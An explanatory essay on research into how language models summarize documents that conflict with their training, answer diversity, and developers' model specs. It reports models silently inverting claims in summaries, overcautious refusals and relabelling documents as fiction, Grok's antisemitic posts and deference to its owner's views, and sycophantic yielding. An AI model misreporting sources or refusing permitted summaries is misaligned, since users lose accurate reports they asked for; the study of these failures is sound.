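In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how 22 versions of language models summarize documents that conflict with what the models have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each pair describing an invented study by several institutions. The documents in each pair differ only in the study's conclusion. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which is standard medical advice, and the second concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs, which raises the risk of sudden infant death.

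The model has to summarize each document in one sentence. A second model then gives the summary one of eight labels. For the document about sleeping on the stomach, the labels would apply as follows:

| Label | What the summary does |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Reports that the study confirmed the advice to sleep on the stomach |
| Transparent disclaimer | Reports this and adds a separate note that it conflicts with medical evidence |
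| Hedging | Weakens "confirmed" to "claims" or "suggests" |
| Editorial labeling | Adds a word such as "falsely" |
| Appended correction | Reports the advice, then contradicts it after a "however" |
| Interpretive reframing | Describes the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment |
| Refusal | Declines to summarize |
| Silent inversion | Reports that the study recommended sleeping on the back |

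Only the first two count as faithful. The main measure is the share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with what models have learned, minus the share when it conflicts. Every model was faithful less often when the claim conflicted. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points for an early version of the open model Tulu 3 to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (99.0% against 66.7%).

A mild hedge adds as much to the gap as a reversal does. Even "according to the document" counts as hedging, though a careful journalist might write that about any study. Silent inversion is much worse, because the reader has no way to notice it. The next table covers the 386 conflicting documents in the safety group, which contain health misinformation, scientific misinformation and stereotypes about social groups.

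| Model | Faithful | Silent inversion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after fine-tuning | 90.9% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Tulu 3 70B after preference training (DPO) | 36.3% | 46.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 1.3% | 46.6% |

GPT-4o silently inverted 8.2% of all 940 conflicting documents, and Tulu 3 70B after DPO inverted 23.9%. Claude's low rate in the table shows that a model can be unfaithful without misleading anyone, because users can see a refusal.

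Preference training greatly increased silent inversion in Tulu. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that raters had penalized answers that repeat harmful claims, and that the models overgeneralized from this. To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. Removing the examples reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety documents, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on plain facts and mathematics. Safety training therefore explains part of the problem, but most of the gap remained without it.

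The study did not test training aimed at factuality, but some fact-checking rewards could have a similar effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a binary reward that is zero whenever an answer contradicts the retrieved evidence, so an accurate summary of a false document might receive no reward. A developer could avoid this by checking summaries against the source document instead of the web.

Silent inversion is also much rarer with ordinary writing. When seven models summarized 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, they inverted the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses. When the request was simple, 37–46% of the summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. The invented documents present their claims as confirmed findings of large studies, which seems to prompt stronger corrections than a casual post does.

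### Settled claims and open questions

The documents include 52 pairs on scientific misinformation, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and 102 on open scientific questions, such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness. The table shows the share of summaries of conflicting documents that were faithful. Zahraei and colleagues don't report summary results for these two categories separately, so the second column combines health and scientific misinformation, and the third combines open scientific questions with political, historical and moral ones.

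| Model | Health and scientific misinformation | Contested subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 97.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B, final version | 44.2% | 94.4% |

The models rarely altered claims about contested subjects, probably because they had not learned one firm answer on each. However, the third column also includes a document claiming that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated, which historians do not regard as an open question.

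Claude's large overall gap has little to do with science. It faithfully summarized only 25.2% of the documents containing stereotypes, but it did better than the other four models in the table on health and science.

Zahraei and colleagues tested the reward model released with Tulu 3, which scores answers in place of a human rater. They gave it pairs of prepared answers, one faithful to a document and one not. The faithful answer scored higher in 97.5% of pairs on open scientific questions and 68.3% of those on scientific misinformation, but in only 23.1% of those on plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. A model trained on these scores would learn to correct a document's simplest errors even when the user wanted a summary. The size of the effect is uncertain because the prepared answers were cruder than real ones. When the researchers used real summaries of safety documents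 instead, neither kind of answer scored significantly higher.

### One leaflet, two readers

Suppose a parent photographs a leaflet that recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs and asks a chatbot to summarize it. The chatbot replies that the leaflet recommends putting them to sleep on their backs. The parent follows this advice, and the baby is safer than if the summary had been accurate.

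Suppose a health official asks the same chatbot to summarize 500 leaflets so that she can withdraw any that give dangerous advice. Twenty recommend putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. If the chatbot silently inverted safety documents at GPT-4o's rate, its summaries would show about three of the 20 as giving correct advice. She would leave those three in clinics, where parents would read the dangerous advice.

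With a faithful summary and a separate warning, the parent would have learned that the leaflet was wrong, which the silent correction concealed, and the official would have found all 20.

The same habit could interfere with retrieval. A model trained before November 2026 might dismiss a retrieved copy of the matrix multiplication proof as a mistake. Zahraei and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to reason before summarizing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 36.7% of the conflicting documents as fiction, satire or something similar, as well as 30.9% of the documents whose claims it should have accepted. The model had some reason to be suspicious, since the studies were invented, but the user had asked only what the documents reported.

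Telling a model to report only what the document states raised the share of faithful summaries of conflicting documents from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude, but lowered it from 86.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 3 12B. The instruction also told the model not to add its own knowledge, so Gemma stopped adding the disclaimers that had let it report a claim and openly disagree with it.

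Zahraei and colleagues retrained Tulu 3 8B, a model that had not responded well to such instructions. They repeated its preference training with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred one, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether retraining made the model less safe or less capable.

### How much answers vary

A model can leave every document intact and still offer users a narrow range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They then turned every response into a vector to measure how similar the responses were, with identical responses scoring 1.

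In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison behind these figures. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as a reference, and those naturally score close to zero. Two responses to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score fairly high even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of same-request pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times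 as often, so some of the sameness is real. Without people's responses to the same requests, it is unclear how much of it is specific to AI.

In the reanalysis, the metaphor of time as a river still appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects tested. Changing the prompt increased the variety of responses, so users can partly fix the problem themselves.

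Metaphors reveal little about knowledge. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims instead. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. A program split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, is calculated from the share p of claims in each group:

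diversity = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

The diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, the score is 1.8.

The expression inside the exponential is the entropy that Farquhar and colleagues treated as a warning sign of hallucination. Here, a high value is better because a question about the origin of life has several serious hypotheses, whereas a question about a launch date has one right answer. A developer who rewarded low entropy on every question would push a model towards a single hypothesis on open questions.

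Wright and colleagues' statistical model gives these averages:

| Source of the claims | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| The top 40 Google results for each topic | 3,111 |

Retrieval increased diversity by about 70%. Topics with more varied search results gained more. The searches ran in the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. For topics tied to five of eight other countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language.

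GPT-5 came closest to the search results, with a diversity of 2,621. Most model families became more varied with each release, but within a generation, larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material.

Another possibility is that smaller models make more errors. The study did not check whether claims were true, so ten different false dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall would raise the score. The comparison with search also favors search, because few people read 40 pages on a topic. A better measure for this purpose would count only supported claims and use open scientific questions.

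### Whether factual training is the cause

Neither study of variety in answers compares a model before and after factual training, so neither can show that such training makes answers less varied. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why different models give similar answers, and mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible explanations. Either could make answers alike even if no developer had tried to improve accuracy.

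OpenAI trained the GPT-5 generation of models to hallucinate less, yet GPT-5's answers were more varied than those of earlier OpenAI models. This is mild evidence that factual training doesn't greatly reduce variety, but it doesn't settle the question because much else changed between releases, including the models' training data, size and reasoning.

Factual training could still plausibly narrow the range of hypotheses a model mentions. Several fact-checking rewards produced shorter answers with fewer claims, and a minority hypothesis is easy to cut because fewer pages support it. But shorter answers need not be narrower overall. If a model asked about the origin of life mentioned vents in one answer and ponds in the next, each answer would be brief, but the range across answers would stay the same.

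Researchers could separate these effects by training two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for supported claims and the other for clear writing. They could then compare the range of true claims about open questions, and of established facts, that each copy gives. If only the first copy offered fewer hypotheses after training, factual training would be the likely cause. Current evidence shows that narrow answers accompany modern training in general, but the role of factual training is unknown.

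### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier revision committed OpenAI to intellectual freedom, which its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes that revision as calling refusal to discuss a topic "a form of agenda". The 2025 versions also told models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views on a subject, particularly those that reliable sources support. This gave mainstream sources more weight but still allowed others.

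Other goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limited this freedom, including preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. The second goal gives a company some reason to prefer a conventional answer even when an unusual one would be harmless.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI, October 2026). Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and a user's instructions are usually the clearest sign of that intent. For the official with 500 leaflets, faithfulness to intent favors reporting what each leaflet recommends, while honesty also allows a separate warning.

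xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a more suspicious view of mainstream sources. In May 2025 it began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. One told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI added instructions to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

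On 8 July, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Four days later it apologized and said the main cause was instead a software change that had fed the account old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and one not to fear offending people. According to xAI, Grok had then copied extremist views from users. The company removed the old instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault.

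The incident is weak evidence about the effect of distrusting the media, because several instructions were acting at once. It does show that skepticism towards one source doesn't keep a model from trusting a worse one. The same month, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. The company then instructed the model to rely on independent analysis instead.

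### Consensus, distrust or the user's premise

The case for defaulting to consensus is that most challenges to established science fail. If 95 of every 100 do, a model that sides with the experts is right 95 times without judging any of the arguments. Users who cannot check an answer gain the most from this. The policy is also easier to test than the alternatives, because scientific assessments and reviews can serve as an answer key.

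Those who distrust mainstream sources can point to cases where experts or authorities were wrong. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for decades, and the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism without a new study to justify it. If a billion people consult models that repeat the same mistake, fewer of them will look for the evidence against it. Officials could also read the American rule on "truth-seeking" as supporting this distrust. But a model that discounts mainstream sources still needs some way to choose among the others, and a newspaper's rejection of a claim doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

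A third policy is to work within the user's premise and say which parts are established. This respects the user's reason for asking, which the model often cannot determine, and still gives them what they need to judge the answer. The "transparent disclaimer" label used by Zahraei and colleagues is a small example. Gemma 3 27B gave such a disclaimer for 24.4% of the conflicting safety documents, so models can do this without special training.

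The three policies give different help to a novelist who wants a speech for an astronomer in 1600 who believes the Sun circles the Earth. A model that applied consensus mechanically would correct the character and spoil the scene, although a sensible version would recognize that a character's lines are not factual claims. Distrust of modern astronomers would not help. Working within the premise produces the best speech, but the details must still be accurate for the period. The astronomer could argue that the stars show no visible shift as the Earth supposedly moves, a serious objection at the time, but he could not mention a telescope. Any note about modern astronomy belongs outside the speech, and this novelist probably doesn't need one.

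A student who asks about cold fusion needs more help with the science. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce it. A short consensus answer, that the claim failed, would be correct but wouldn't teach the student how anyone found out. A distrustful model might suggest that physicists had suppressed the discovery. Under the third policy, the model would explain what the chemists measured and why they thought it was fusion, then describe the failed replications and the absence of the radiation expected from fusion. If the student asked only for the supporters' arguments, the model could give them and add one sentence on the state of the evidence.

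Deferring to scientific consensus does the most harm when a model's user is a scientist with a new hypothesis. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused most of them. If chatbots had existed then, one that only repeated the accepted view would have discouraged them, though its objections would have shown them what they had to prove. One that rejected medical opinion would have encouraged them, along with every researcher whose idea was wrong. A chatbot that reasoned from their hypothesis could have told them that antibiotics should stop ulcers from returning, which they could test, and that nobody had yet shown this. Trials later did, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

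The third policy suits all three users best but is the hardest to carry out. The model has to know what is established, so it depends on the same assessments and reviews as the consensus policy and repeats their mistakes. It also has to keep marking the difference as a conversation goes on. In Cheon's tests, Llama became less assertive about established climate facts over five skeptical turns. A user can also misuse the premise by asking for a fictional doctor's leaflet against vaccines and then distributing it as real. A disclaimer outside the text would not prevent that, because the user could delete it.
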